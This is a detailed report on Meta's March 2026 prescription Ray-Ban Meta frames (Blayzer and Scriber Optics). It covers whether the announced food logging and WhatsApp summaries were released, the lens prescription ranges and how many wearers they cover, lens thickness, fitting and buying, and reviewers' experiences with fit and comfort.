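# Meta's prescription Ray-Ban glasses of March 2026, with food logging and WhatsApp summaries

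## The March 2026 announcement and what was delivered

Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops them with EssilorLuxottica, which owns the Ray-Ban brand. They look much like ordinary Ray-Bans and have no screen. People use them to take photos and videos, make calls, listen to music and ask questions of Meta AI, the company's assistant, which answers aloud. Meta also sells a more expensive model, Meta Ray-Ban Display, with a small screen in the right lens and a wristband that detects finger movements.

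On 31 March 2026 the two companies announced two frames for people who wear prescription lenses, Ray-Ban Meta Blayzer Optics and Ray-Ban Meta Scriber Optics, together called the Optics Styles. Meta also promised new software for its glasses, including spoken summaries of WhatsApp chats and a food log that the wearer fills in by voice or photo. The companies gave a price and a sale date for the frames, but Meta said only that the summaries and the food log would come "soon", and it takes some work to find out what happened to them.

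### How the glasses answer a question

The glasses pair with a phone that runs the Meta AI app, and most of the AI runs on Meta's servers. Meta's *How to use AI glasses* lists the app and wireless internet access as requirements. Without a connection, an owner can still take photos, use some voice controls and listen to audio from a phone over Bluetooth, but cannot use Meta AI.

The wearer starts Meta AI by saying "Hey Meta" or, according to Meta's instructions, by holding a finger on the touchpad. To ask about something in view, the wearer can begin the request with "look and", which makes the camera take a photo, or can take a photo first and ask about it within a few seconds. According to UploadVR, a news site that covers headsets and smart glasses, a plain question such as "what kind of plant is this?" also triggers the camera.

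Meta says that for any question about the wearer's surroundings, the glasses then send the photo to its cloud, where a model works out an answer, and the speakers play the reply as speech. According to the summary of Meta's documentation in Gear Live's *Meta’s Screenless Ray-Bans Now Do Turn-by-Turn Walking Directions* (2026), simple requests run on the glasses, while tasks such as plotting a route go through the paired phone and the app.

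Meta (2026) told owners in July that photos they take for their own gallery stay on the glasses until they import them to a phone, and that nobody else sees them unless the owner shares them. Using Meta AI counts as sharing, so asking it how much protein is in a plate of pasta sends the picture off the glasses. Meta also stores voice interactions in a log that owners can open in the app, and may use both machine learning and trained human reviewers on what it stores, according to its *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses*. Owners may also send a picture by accident. UploadVR pointed out that glasses which respond to ordinary phrasing are more likely to capture a frame after mistaking some other sound for "Hey Meta".

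### Two frames with a price and a date

Meta's *Introducing Our First AI Glasses Built For Prescriptions* lists prices from $499, with US preorders opening on the day of the announcement on Meta's and Ray-Ban's websites. Optical retailers in the US and "select international markets" were to have the frames from 14 April. Meta had launched the standard version of the same hardware generation, Gen 2, at $379 in September 2025, so the cheapest prescription-oriented pair cost $120 more than the cheapest standard pair had at launch.

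Blayzer Optics is rectangular and comes in two sizes, Standard and Large. Scriber Optics is rounder and comes in one. The clearest account of what the extra money buys is UploadVR's *Ray-Ban Meta Optics Styles Promise "All-Day Comfort" For Prescriptions*, which compares the new frames with the rest of the Gen 2 line. Most of the differences concern fit:

- The hinges open 10 degrees wider than the standard ones, to reduce pressure on the sides of the head.
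- The nose pads come off, so that a wearer can swap them for a pair that suits the nose.
- An optician can bend the temple tips, the ends of the arms that hook behind the ears.

The only electronic difference UploadVR knew of is an extra microphone near the nose pads, bringing the total from five to six. Battery life is still 8 hours, and the charging case, now dark brown, still holds six full recharges.

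These adjustments are sensible and familiar to opticians from ordinary spectacles. People could already order earlier Ray-Ban Meta glasses with prescription lenses, and Meta noted in a longer version of its announcement that many did. The new glasses added a frame that an optician can fit properly. Reviews and details of the lens limits are needed to judge whether this makes the glasses comfortable all day and whether they take "nearly all prescriptions", as Meta stated.

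Meta offered the food log and WhatsApp summaries to owners of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses generally (Oakley Meta is a sports-oriented sister line), and to owners of Meta Ray-Ban Display. The Optics Styles had no exclusive AI functions, so a buyer who wanted the food log could get it with the $379 pair as well as with Blayzer Optics.

### Two features due "soon"

Meta said wearers would log food by speaking a short prompt or taking a quick photo, from which Meta AI would extract "key nutrition details" and add an entry to a log in the Meta AI app. The wearer could then ask a question such as Meta's example, "What should I eat to increase my energy?", and get an answer that took the log and personal goals into account. Meta said the feature would reach US adults with Ray-Ban Meta or Oakley Meta glasses "soon" and owners of Meta Ray-Ban Display "later this summer". It gave no date beyond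 "in the future" for a version that would detect a meal and log it unprompted.

A wearer can say "Hey Meta, catch me up on my messages" to get a short summary of a WhatsApp group chat, or ask for a single detail, such as "What did Jamie suggest for dinner?", which Meta calls recall. UploadVR's *Meta Glasses Getting Nutrition Tracking, WhatsApp Summaries, Display Recording & More* explains that the models without a screen could already read WhatsApp messages aloud, which is fine for the occasional message but too much for a busy group chat. Meta also stated that the summaries run "on-device" and keep WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, which lets only the devices in a chat read its messages. If so, the summaries are processed very differently from the houseplant question, and the claim needs its own technical evidence.

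Meta said WhatsApp summaries would also arrive "soon", but only in its Early Access Program, which tries features on volunteers before general release. The program is open only in the US and Canada, and owners join through the device settings in the Meta AI app. Meta says participants will be notified of new features, which then appear in a list under the same settings.

Some press coverage described features that Meta had announced as upcoming as if they were already available. Geekspin's *Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses now watch what you eat* said the glasses "can now identify and log meals". The web address of a Gizmodo article contains "can now track", although the article's text says owners will "soon" be able to photograph and log their food. UploadVR used "soon" throughout and attributed the descriptions to Meta. A headline from the week of the launch is therefore poor evidence that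 a feature exists.

### What Meta's release notes contain

Meta's list of software updates for its glasses provides better evidence. The table gives the main additions for Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses from December 2025 on. The rows up to v26 are based on Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) as of late July. The row for v128 is based on Gear Live's report, and the row for v129 on Schoon (2026), *Meta rolling out audio upgrades, turn-by-turn navigation for Ray-Ban smart glasses*, and Keverenge (2026), *Your Meta glasses just got better at telling you where to go*.

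| Update | Date | Main additions | Region and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| v21 | Week of 16 December 2025 | Hyperlapse and slow-motion video; Spotify music to match the view | Music matching in English only |
| v22 | Week of 3 February 2026 | Conversation focus, which amplifies the voice of the person talking to the wearer; Dutch | Conversation focus in Early Access, US and Canada |
| v23 | Week of 10 March 2026 | Follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Meta"; five more languages for live translation; ski and snowboard statistics | Follow-ups in the US and Canada; new languages in Early Access; statistics with a compatible Garmin device |
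| v24 | Week of 9 April 2026 | AI photo editing in the Meta AI app | None listed |
| v25 | Week of 14 May 2026 | Spoken email recall; autocapture, which films an outing and cuts a highlights video | Email in English, US and Canada; autocapture in Early Access, US and Canada |
| v26 | Week of 29 June 2026 | Muse Spark; Meta One subscription; wider release of conversation focus; WhatsApp voice chats; 14 more translation languages | Conversation focus gradually in 21 countries |
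| v128 | Reported 1 September 2026 | Spoken walking directions; spatial audio | Directions in the US, Puerto Rico, Canada and "select cities" |
| v129 | Reported 5 October 2026 | Mono audio; left-right balance | Gradual rollout |

The jump from v26 to v128 looks like a change of numbering. Meta's *How to check feature availability for AI glasses* gives "firmware v126 or later" as the requirement for certain golf apps, which suggests that v26 and v126 are the same release. Each date marks the week in which a rollout starts, and rollouts can be slow and patchy. Keverenge relayed a report from a British owner of first-generation glasses who had v129 in early October but still lacked conversation focus, more than three months after Meta had put the UK on its list of countries.

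These notes do not list food logging or WhatsApp summaries. The frames reached opticians around the same week as v24, which added only photo editing. Two other entries could be mistaken for WhatsApp summaries. Email recall in v25 lets a wearer catch up on an inbox by voice, but Meta AI reads out emails, not WhatsApp messages. The WhatsApp entry in v26 covers voice chats, which let the owner start a group call on the phone and keep listening through the glasses.

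The gap stands out more because Meta delivered most of the other software in the same announcement roughly on time. It had promised that everyone with Meta Ray-Ban Display would soon be able to write messages with a finger, that they could record what the display shows, and that walking directions on the display would cover every US city in May. Meta lists all three in its notes for the week of 14 May. It had also promised live translation in 20 languages by summer, and the 14 additional languages came with v26. Four of the six promised software features therefore have a dated entry, but the food log and the WhatsApp summaries do not.

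The notes are incomplete, so a feature missing from them may still have arrived. Conversation focus is the clearest example. Jaloza, in *AI Glasses v21 Software Update*, announced for Meta in December 2025 that the company was beginning to roll it out to Early Access users, but the notes list it only under v22, seven weeks later. The golf apps are also missing from the v26 entry, if v26 and v126 are the same version. WhatsApp summaries were an Early Access feature too, so a quiet start with a small group is quite possible. The food log is in the phone app and might arrive with an app update, although Meta did list v24's photo editing tools, which are also in the app.

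Meta's help centre for the glasses has articles on timers, reminders, Garmin workouts and tracking snow sports. Its American index had no article on a food log or on WhatsApp summaries in June 2026, and neither did the British one in August. The British index does include at least one feature not offered in Britain, asking Meta AI questions by finger-writing, which was available only to Early Access users in the US and Canada. At the end of July, about when the food log was due on Meta Ray-Ban Display, Meta published a long post about new functions for that model. The post includes an example about food ("is this a good source of fiber?") but does not mention a log. The accounts of v128 and v129 in Gear Live and Keverenge do not mention either feature.

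As of early October 2026, Meta had announced both features, but the release of either remained unconfirmed. The evidence against release is stronger for the food log than for the WhatsApp summaries. A nutrition feature for every adult owner in the US would normally get a help page, an entry in the notes and some publicity, and these records show none of them. A trial of WhatsApp summaries among volunteers could leave far fewer records.

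By then Meta also had newer hardware. Schoon (2026) reported in *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* that the company had launched Gen 3 in late September.

### Muse Spark and Meta One

The largest change owners received was a new model behind the assistant. In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its division for advanced AI. Soon afterwards, Meta began gradually moving it onto Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses, according to Mukherjee (2026) in *Meta Ray-Ban Display Glasses get a long-awaited AI upgrade*. The notes list it under v26, in the week of 29 June. Meta said it was available on those glasses in the US and Canada. Meta Ray-Ban Display received it in the US at the end of July, according to Android Authority's *Meta Ray-Ban smart glasses are getting smarter* (2026).

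The wearer still starts the houseplant question with "Hey Meta" and hears a spoken answer, but a different model interprets the picture and composes the reply. Meta promised smarter answers, a better understanding of what the camera sees and more useful suggestions through the day. Mukherjee described the earlier assistant as decent at playing music but less impressive when asked about what was in front of it. Meta gave no measurement of the improvement in either the release notes or the July post.

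With Muse Spark, a wearer can look at a packet and get an assessment of whether it is a good source of fibre. This provides the "in-the-moment" half of what Meta promised in March. The other half was a record of meals that accumulates and shapes later advice, which an answer about a single packet does not provide. People who saw the glasses answer questions about food may well have concluded that the food log had arrived.

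Meta One, the subscription that appeared alongside Muse Spark in v26, covers premium features on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp and additional AI use. For the glasses, Meta lists two benefits of its Premium plan: "expanded access" to conversation focus, and premium device support. That description does not include the food log, WhatsApp summaries, photography, calls or ordinary questions to Meta AI.

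Conversation focus had begun as a trial for Early Access users the previous December. Henderson (2026), in *Meta locks essential Ray-Bans feature behind a paywall*, objected that Meta was charging for something that runs on the glasses rather than in the cloud. The objection has some force, because a function that runs on the glasses uses hardware the owner has already paid for, whereas every question sent to Meta's servers costs the company money, which is a reason to charge heavy users. Henderson wrote that a subscription "will be required", while Meta's phrase "expanded access" implies that some use remains free. Meta did not specify the free allowance in the notes.

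The history of conversation focus is probably a better guide than the wording of the March announcement for someone deciding whether to pay $499. The feature was released more widely about half a year after it first appeared in Early Access, and Meta added a paid plan in the meantime. Meta has not said that WhatsApp summaries will follow the same path, but they were due to start in the same program, and the announcement gave no price for them and no date for leaving Early Access.

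## Lens specifications: which prescriptions the glasses can take

Meta announced in March that its new $499 Optics Styles frames "support nearly all prescriptions", but gave no numbers. Its partner used weaker wording. EssilorLuxottica (2026) wrote that the frames were accessible to "far more prescription wearers", and its Ray-Ban brand tells shoppers that they support "most prescriptions".

By September Meta had specified a range of -12.00 to +6.00 diopters. That would cover about 98% or 99% of the single-vision lenses sold in Portugal, the country with the most usable figures. For months after the launch, however, Meta's product page gave a much narrower range. The wider range also applies to cheaper frames.

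### How to read a prescription

A prescription gives several numbers for each eye. The sphere is the main power of the lens, negative for short sight and positive for long sight. Its value in diopters is one divided by the focal length in metres, so a +2.00 lens focuses distant light half a metre away. The cylinder is extra power in one direction only. It corrects astigmatism, in which the eye focuses more strongly in one direction than at right angles to it. The axis, an angle up to 180 degrees, is the orientation at which the lab sets the cylinder. Some people also need prism, which shifts the image sideways or up and down to help the two eyes work together.

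Most people have single-vision lenses, which LensCrafters describes as "one power from edge to edge". Progressive lenses change gradually from a distance power at the top to a reading power lower down, and people mostly start to need them in their forties. The lab also needs the pupillary distance, the gap in millimetres between the centres of the pupils, to place the optical centre of each lens in front of the eye. A centring error matters more in a strong lens. Looking 3 mm from the centre of a -2.00 lens produces 0.6 units of unwanted prism, compared with 3.6 in a -12.00 lens.

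Meta decides whether a prescription is eligible by its total power, which is sphere plus cylinder. A prescription with a sphere of -5.00 and a cylinder of -1.50 has a total power of -6.50, which is outside a limit of ±6.00 even though the sphere alone is within it.

Opticians can write the same lens in two ways. A sphere of -5.00 with a cylinder of -1.50 is the same as a sphere of -6.50 with a cylinder of +1.50 and the axis turned by 90 degrees. Adding sphere and cylinder gives -6.50 for the first version but -5.00 for the second, which looks eligible. Anyone with a plus cylinder and a prescription close to a limit should ask the retailer which version it uses.

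### Why strong lenses are hard to fit

A lens for short sight is thin in the middle and thick at the edge. Simple geometry gives a good estimate of the difference. A curved surface of radius R drops away from flat by about r²/2R at a distance r from its centre, and the power of a thin lens depends on the difference in curvature between its two surfaces. Combining the two gives:

extra edge thickness ≈ P × r² / (2(n − 1))

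Here P is the power in diopters without its sign, r is the distance from the optical centre to the edge in metres, and n is the refractive index, which measures how strongly the material bends light. The result is about 2.8 mm for a -6 lens with r = 25 mm and n = 1.67, and about 5.6 mm for a -12 lens with the same r and n. The lens also needs a millimetre or two at the centre to keep it from breaking.

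A higher refractive index makes the lens thinner. Meta's *Prescription AI glasses* recommends ordinary plastic (1.50) for prescriptions up to ±2.00, polycarbonate (1.59) up to ±4.00 and a high-index material (1.67) for anything from -12.00 to +6.00. The edge of the -12.00 lens would gain 7.5 mm in ordinary plastic and 5.6 mm in the expensive high-index material, a quarter less.

Frame size matters too, because the formula squares r. According to Meta, Scriber Optics has 49 mm wide lenses and a 19 mm bridge, so the centres of the two openings are 68 mm apart. Someone whose pupils are 62 mm apart looks through a point 3 mm closer to the nose than the centre of each opening. The outer edge is then 27.5 mm from that point, and a -12 lens gains 6.8 mm of thickness there. In Skyler, a standard Gen 2 cat-eye frame with 52 mm lenses and a 20 mm bridge, the same person's lens would gain 8.6 mm. Meta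 gives the same prescription range for both frames, but a very short-sighted buyer would get a visibly thinner lens in the Scriber.

Thick lenses are also heavy. In a round lens 50 mm across, the average extra thickness is half the extra thickness at the edge, so a -12 lens contains about 5.5 cubic centimetres more plastic than a lens with no power. At a typical density for 1.67 plastic, that adds around 7 grams per lens, or 15 grams for the pair. Meta lists the slimmer Scriber frame at 49.2 grams and the Skyler at 53 grams, so strong lenses can add about four times the weight that the Scriber saves. The added weight is all at the front, where it rests mostly on the nose.

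The rim is only a few millimetres deep, so a thick lens sticks out behind it. Near the nose, the lens can push against the pads. A lens for short sight is usually thickest at its outer edge, right beside the hinge. The arms of ordinary spectacles are thin enough to fold past a protruding edge, but the arms of these glasses hold electronics and are bulkier, so a thick lens may stop them from folding flat. Lenses for long sight are thickest in the middle instead.

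None of this sets an exact maximum, so each company has to decide how thick a lens it is willing to sell. Android Central's late-2025 column *Meta glasses are failing people like me* noted that Solos, a rival maker, offered -15.00 to +10.00 with high-index lenses. Another manufacturer's *Smart Glasses Optician Guide* suggests a range of only -8.00 to +4.00.

### The published limits, from late 2025 to November 2026

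Before the Optics Styles, Ray-Ban Meta glasses took prescriptions from -6.00 to +4.00, according to Android Central. Its columnist's prescription was outside that range, so he ordered lenses for a pair of Oakley Meta HSTN from Lensology, a British lens maker. Two launch reports, TechYes' *Meta scriber blayzer prescription smart glasses* (2026) and UC Today's *Meta Doubles Down on AI Eyewear With Prescription-Ready Smart Glasses* (2026), put the earlier limit at ±6. The sources therefore differ on whether the older frames could correct long sight up to +4.00 or +6.00.

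At launch, the range of prescriptions the glasses could take depended on where people bought them. Meta spokesperson Albert Aydin told The Verge that the range for Blayzer and Scriber was "unrestricted" but that customers would have to check with their retailer, according to TechYes. PetaPixel's *Meta’s Two New Smart Glasses are Made for Prescription Users* (2026) also reported that there was no fixed limit but that retailers might have restrictions. UC Today added that people who ordered directly from Meta might face limits and might need an optician for a complex prescription.

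Meta's own website accepted only a limited range of prescriptions. In mid-2026 its page about the Optics Styles, *AI glasses for prescription wearers*, gave the range as -6.00 to +6.00, sphere plus cylinder. A buyer with the -6.50 total worked out above was outside it and would have had to try an optician. The British version of the page had the same limits in August, but it may have been an unrevised copy, since it also offered payment from American health savings accounts and had a button in Danish. The Gadgeteer's *Ray-Ban Meta Prescription Glasses* (2026), a buying guide from May, gave -6.00 to +4.00 for both frames. Android Central had reported the same limits for the older models, and the guide may have carried them over.

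In September, Meta told American customers that they could order lenses across the full range, -12.00 to +6.00, on Meta.com. Its *How to order prescription lenses for AI glasses* gave the same range for Ray-Ban Meta in November. The lens seller Tajima Direct also updated its *Shop Prescription Lenses for Meta Glasses* in September, but still put the limit for Meta.com orders at ±6.00. Meta is the better authority on what its own shop sells, and Tajima Direct profits from customers whom Meta turns away. It is less clear whether Meta began to supply stronger lenses over the summer or only published what opticians could already fit.

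Meta lists the same wider prescription range for standard Gen 2 frames and Oakley Meta HSTN, so the range is no reason to choose the Optics Styles. Its help page gives one range for all Ray-Ban Meta glasses except the Gen 3 Aviator. Someone with a -9.00 prescription could get it in a frame that cost $379 at launch.

Other products accept a narrower range of prescriptions. The Gen 3 Aviator accepts -6.00 to +4.00. Meta Ray-Ban Display accepts -4.00 to +4.00 and only single-vision lenses, because the factory bonds the correction to a lens that contains the display. UploadVR's *Which Prescriptions Meta Ray-Ban Display Supports, And How That Works* also reports a separate limit of 4 diopters of cylinder. Meta says wearers need a new pair if their prescription changes.

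Meta Glasses, a line with Meta's own branding, accept prescriptions from -12.00 to +2.25. Thickness cannot explain the low limit for long sight, since a +2.25 lens adds only about 1 mm of thickness in the middle. One guess is that the more curved front surface these lenses need fits badly in a flat rim. *Meet Meta Glasses*, from the retailer Glasses.com, gives a different range of -8.00 to +6.00, so a buyer who needs +4.00 should get confirmation before paying.

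### How many wearers each range covers

Checking whether "nearly all" is fair requires comparing the ranges with the lenses people wear. The most useful figures come from *Prevalence of refractive error in Portugal estimated from ophthalmic lens manufacturing data* (Alves Carneiro and González-Méijome, 2023), which uses sales data from a company with about 55% of the Portuguese market to report the share of lenses in narrow bands of power. The table applies Meta's limits to the paper's figures for 2020. Where a limit falls inside a band, the table gives the lowest and highest possible share.

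| Range in diopters | Where it applies | Single-vision lenses covered | Progressive lenses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| -6.00 to +6.00 | Optics Styles on Meta's product page, mid-2026 | 95% | 98% |
| -12.00 to +6.00 | Ray-Ban Meta, including Optics Styles, November 2026 | 98–99% | Over 99% |
| -6.00 to +4.00 | Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 Aviator | 87–95% | 92–98% |
| -12.00 to +2.25 | Meta Glasses | 78–91% | 68–93% |
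| -4.00 to +4.00 | Meta Ray-Ban Display | 75–95% | None |

On these figures, "nearly all" fairly describes the range from -12.00 to +6.00. It was generous for ±6.00, which left out about one single-vision lens in 20. The wider range mainly helps very short-sighted people. The share of lenses too strong on the minus side falls from 4.4% to below 1%, while the share at +6.00 or above stays at 0.9%.

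The percentages are approximate. Alves Carneiro and González-Méijome sorted lenses by spherical equivalent (the sphere plus half the cylinder). The -5.00 and -1.50 prescription has a spherical equivalent of -5.75, so the table counts it as covered by ±6.00 although Meta's rule excludes it. At the plus end, the table leaves out some lenses that Meta's rule allows. The percentages are also for individual lenses, and a person needs both eyes in range, so the share of people covered is probably a little lower.

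Strong prescriptions may be more common than the Portuguese data suggest. Moore, Loughman and colleagues (2021), in *Application of big-data for epidemiological studies of refractive error*, analysed another manufacturer's sales of 134 million lenses, nearly all for delivery in Europe. Among lenses with a reading addition, 4.0% were -6.00 or stronger after adjustment to the ages in a European population study, compared with the Portuguese figure of 1.3% for progressive lenses. Moore and colleagues warn that one manufacturer's customers may not be typical, and records from Irish optometrists gave 2.3% for a similar age group. The 98% in the table for progressive lenses could be a few points too high.

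The differences are larger in Japan, where Meta also sells the glasses. In *Distribution and Time Trends of Refractive Errors in Japanese Spectacle Wearers*, Kawasaki, Matsuoka and colleagues (2026) studied 4.5 million people aged 6 to 35 who had bought spectacles from one chain. The average for the right eye was -3.3 diopters, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If the values follow a bell curve, about 38% of those eyes are beyond the -4.00 limit of Meta Ray-Ban Display, and about 12% are at -6.00 or beyond, so a range of ±6.00 would not cover "nearly all" prescriptions there.

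Even the widest range excludes prescriptions beyond -12.00 or +6.00, which some people need after having the eye's natural lens removed and not replaced with an artificial one. Tajima Direct, a competitor, also says that Meta's own service does not offer prism, so anyone who needs it may want to confirm this before ordering. Buyers in either group can use independent lens makers, but doing so may put the warranty at risk.

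### What the hinges, nose pads and temple tips do

Even the right lens does not correct vision properly if the frame holds it in the wrong place. If a -12.00 lens slides 2 mm further from the eye, the wearer would need about -12.30 to see equally well. With a -2.00 lens, the change is too small to notice. Sliding also makes progressive lenses harder to use, because the reading zone drops and the wearer has to lift their chin to look through it. People with strong or progressive lenses therefore have the greatest need for a stable frame, and strong lenses are heavy enough to pull the frame down.

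The hinges open an extra 10 degrees, which lets the arms sit wider before they press on the temples. On a wide head, the arms of a standard frame open as far as they can and then push inward. The Gadgeteer points out that smart glasses have had rigid arms because of the electronics inside, so they cannot flex as much as ordinary ones.

The Optics Styles come with several sets of nose pads, which determine how high the lenses sit, how far they are from the eyes, and how large an area of skin bears the weight. A wearer with progressive lenses would do better to choose the pads before an optician measures the height of the reading zone, since changing them later can move it.

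An optician adjusts the fit by bending the temple tips. A curve that follows the back of the ear keeps the frame from sliding forward, but too sharp a curve pinches. Lucyd, another smart-glasses maker, advises opticians in its training to reshape the back third of the arm if it pinches behind the ear. If the glasses slide down the nose, Lucyd attributes this to too much pantoscopic tilt, the angle at which the bottom of the lens leans towards the cheek, and tells opticians to correct it at the hinge. If one side feels heavier, it advises comparing the two arms, since one may have bent in transit. These instructions are for Lucyd's own frames. Meta describes only the tips of the Optics Styles as adjustable, so an optician should not assume that the rest of the arm will bend.

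These features are no longer unique to the two Optics Styles. Meta's British page for the Scriber describes its fit as available only on those two frames, but Meta's *Compare AI glasses* lists wider-opening hinges, adjustable tips and adjustable nose pads for the Meta Glasses Adventurer too. The Adventurer starts at £269, compared with £429 for the Scriber, and looks like a serious alternative for a short-sighted buyer in Britain. A long-sighted buyer with a prescription above +2.25 would need a frame with a higher limit, such as the Scriber or Oakley Meta HSTN.

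### Buying the lenses

In the US, buyers can order the glasses with prescription lenses from Meta.com, Ray-Ban.com or a certified retailer. They need a valid prescription and their pupillary distance. Meta says delivery typically takes up to 14 days, compared with five to eight weeks for Meta Ray-Ban Display. They can also buy the frame and have lenses fitted later. British buyers of the Optics Styles on Meta's website have to have their lenses fitted later. The £429 frame comes with temporary clear lenses, which Meta says are not for daily wear.

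The $499 starting price does not include prescription lenses, according to The Gadgeteer, and their cost depends on the type, material and coatings. The Gadgeteer found that independent labs charge $45 to $210 for lenses for standard Ray-Ban Meta frames, with progressive lenses at the upper end. If lenses for the Optics Styles cost the same, a complete pair comes to between $544 and $709 before insurance. Meta advertises prescription AI glasses from $324, but that is the starting price for a range that includes audio-only frames and Meta Glasses. UploadVR reported that adding a prescription to Meta Ray-Ban Display cost $200, which brought the total to $1,000.

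Independent lenses are easy to fit, but fitting them can void the warranty. According to VR Optician's *Ray-Ban Blayzer Optics (54) Installation Instructions*, the owner pushes the old lens out at its bottom outer corner, then inserts the new one from the nose side and presses around the edge until it snaps in. Meta tells American owners of Ray-Ban Meta that the manufacturer's warranty stays valid only if a retailer certified by EssilorLuxottica adds the lenses. For Meta Glasses, it allows any optician and promises a free replacement if the frame breaks during fitting. Meta also sells an extended warranty, which covers prescription lenses in the Optics Styles but not in standard Gen 2 frames.

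American vision insurance can reduce the cost, but how it applies depends on the shop. Meta.com treats vision insurance as out-of-network, so the customer pays in full and then asks the insurer for partial reimbursement. Meta cannot check what a plan will pay and tells buyers to confirm it first. Ray-Ban.com accepts most plans and deducts the benefit at checkout. Customers can also pay Meta from a health savings account or flexible spending account, which hold untaxed money for medical costs.

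Professional bodies offer buyers little guidance on the frames. *EssilorLuxottica and Meta introduce optical-first AI glasses models* (2026), in the magazine of Britain's Association of Optometrists (AOP), summarises EssilorLuxottica's announcement and takes no position on whether opticians should recommend the glasses. The trade publication EyeSmart, in its *Industry News*, called the support for single-vision, progressive and light-reactive lenses a meaningful step forward for eyecare professionals, but it based that on the companies' description of the frames, not on a fitting trial.

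## Reviews by people who wore the glasses

Meta describes the Optics Styles as "the most comfortable glasses we've ever designed". At least five people reviewed them in 2026 after wearing a pair for a week or more, and all five ended up happy with the fit. One had to go back to the shop first because his glasses started sliding down his nose within minutes.

### The reviewers and their glasses

Engadget's *Ray-Ban Meta Optics review*, from June, covers two weeks with a Scriber that Meta had sent. The reviewer used it as an everyday pair and described the prescription as "not super high-powered". Lynch (2026) reviewed the same frame for the British magazine Shortlist after about a month, in *Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics Gen 2 review*. TechRadar's *After three weeks wearing the Meta Ray-Ban Scriber Optics* is by a writer who has tested dozens of smart glasses and took this pair on his honeymoon.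 In July, Henderson (2026) reviewed a Blayzer he was trying for the gadget magazine T3, in *I wore Ray-Ban Meta Optics for a week*. He has a light distance prescription and also needs help with reading, so he had progressive lenses, called varifocals in Britain.

The most informative account is Aestumanda's *Ray-Ban Meta Blayzer Optics review* (2026), by Colin Hughes, a former BBC producer who uses a wheelchair and campaigns for accessible technology. He is the only one of the five reviewers known to have paid for his glasses, which he ordered from a London branch of the optician David Clulow.

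| Reviewer | Frame and lenses | Time worn | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engadget | Scriber, blue light filter | Two weeks | 7.4 out of 10; a better fit, but "extremely expensive" |
| Lynch | Scriber | About a month | Ready to wear smart glasses seven days a week |
| TechRadar | Scriber, Transitions lenses | Three weeks | The pair to recommend to glasses wearers, despite nerves about public hostility |
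| Henderson | Blayzer, Transitions varifocals | One week | "The smartest option for glasses wearers" |
| Hughes | Blayzer, Transitions varifocals | A week before refitting, several days after | Five stars |

The most common complaint was the price. Transitions lenses, which darken in sunlight, add to it, but Engadget's configuration came to over $700 before tax and shipping even without them. Hughes paid more than £1,000, and his lenses cost more than the £429 frame.

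In *Will Meta's New Prescription Ray-Bans Truly Accommodate the Bespectacled?*, UploadVR's Kyle Riesenbeck wrote that his Blayzer was on its way and promised a review, but UploadVR does not appear to have published one. It would have been especially useful because his prescription, -4.25 in both eyes, is just too strong for Meta Ray-Ban Display, and he had owned Wayfarers from both earlier generations of Ray-Ban Meta. Hughes and the reviewers at Engadget and TechRadar did not give their prescriptions in diopters.

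### Weight and fit

The Optics Styles are barely lighter than Meta's other glasses. According to Hughes, Meta lists the standard Blayzer at around 49 grams and the standard Gen 2 Wayfarer at 51, a difference of about 4%. Android Authority's *Meta's new Ray-Ban glasses aim to replace your regular prescription frames* (2026) called the new frames only marginally lighter and questioned Meta's pitch for that reason.

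An older review suggests that 2 grams matters little. Laptop Mag's *Ray-Ban Meta Smart Glasses review* describes switching from ordinary Ray-Bans of about 45 grams to a first-generation smart pair of 50.8 grams and barely noticing the difference. If the Optics Styles are more comfortable, it is probably because of how they sit on the face.

Engadget's reviewer had found that nearly every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses slipped. Swapping the Scriber's "universal fit" nose pads for the "high bridge" set immediately reduced the slipping, and the frame stayed on better than the Gen 2 Wayfarers the reviewer had tested the year before. The reviewer also credited the wider-opening hinges and did not feel the pressure around the ears that many other frames cause. TechRadar's writer found that the right nose pads stopped the glasses slipping, and he wore them comfortably for hours at a time.

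Hughes's review gives a rough before-and-after test of adjusting the arms. All his earlier Ray-Ban Meta frames had slid unless he added aftermarket nose pads and silicone sleeves, which lasted two or three weeks. His new Blayzer also slid after a brief first fitting. He put on the largest nose pads in the box before going back a week later, when a member of staff heated the arms and bent them at the back, checking the fit several times. Hughes spent the next few hours out in warm weather, going over slopes, dropped kerbs and speed bumps with a sweaty nose, and the glasses did not slide.

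The wearer, frame and lenses were the same before and after, so this is better evidence than a comparison with a different model remembered from last year. It also suggests that the bending made the difference, since he already had the largest pads on. Engadget's reviewer got a good fit from the pads alone and never had the tips shaped. The adjustment needed evidently depends on the wearer's face, and a buyer may need a careful optician to get the benefit of the $499 frame. Hughes cannot push his glasses back up himself, so a poor fit makes them unusable for him. TechRadar's writer says owners can also adjust the tips at home, but Meta describes this as a job for an optician, which seems wiser with expensive lenses in the frame.

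Meta calls the Optics Styles "most comfortable" only in comparison with its own earlier glasses, and the reviewers agree. Engadget's reviewer said early in the review that the Scriber was "probably" the most comfortable Ray-Ban Meta pair, and by the end that it "definitely" was. Hughes said the Blayzer was the first pair of smart glasses he could wear comfortably all day without someone having to reposition them.

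The glasses are still less comfortable than ordinary spectacles. TechRadar's writer noted that Meta's glasses are chunkier and can feel more rigid, and Engadget's reviewer found the Scriber oversized.

Meta has also released other glasses since March. Bell (2026), in *Meta Glasses review* for Engadget, gave the cheaper Meta Glasses 8 out of 10, a higher score than the Optics Styles got, but said they felt less premium. In November, Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, judged the newest Ray-Bans only slightly better than other recent models. These overall verdicts take price into account, so they don't show which pair is the most comfortable.

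### Battery life and charging

Meta's claim of eight hours of battery life assumes fairly light use. Meta tested pre-production Gen 2 hardware with 51 minutes of audio, 19 minutes of calls, seven minutes of live streaming, six one-minute videos, ten photos, three conversations with Meta AI, and some messages and notifications. The timed activities add up to 83 minutes, so the glasses were doing little for most of the eight hours. Ray-Ban now promises "over 8 hours" for the Optics Styles, compared with "up to 8 hours" for other Gen 2 frames.

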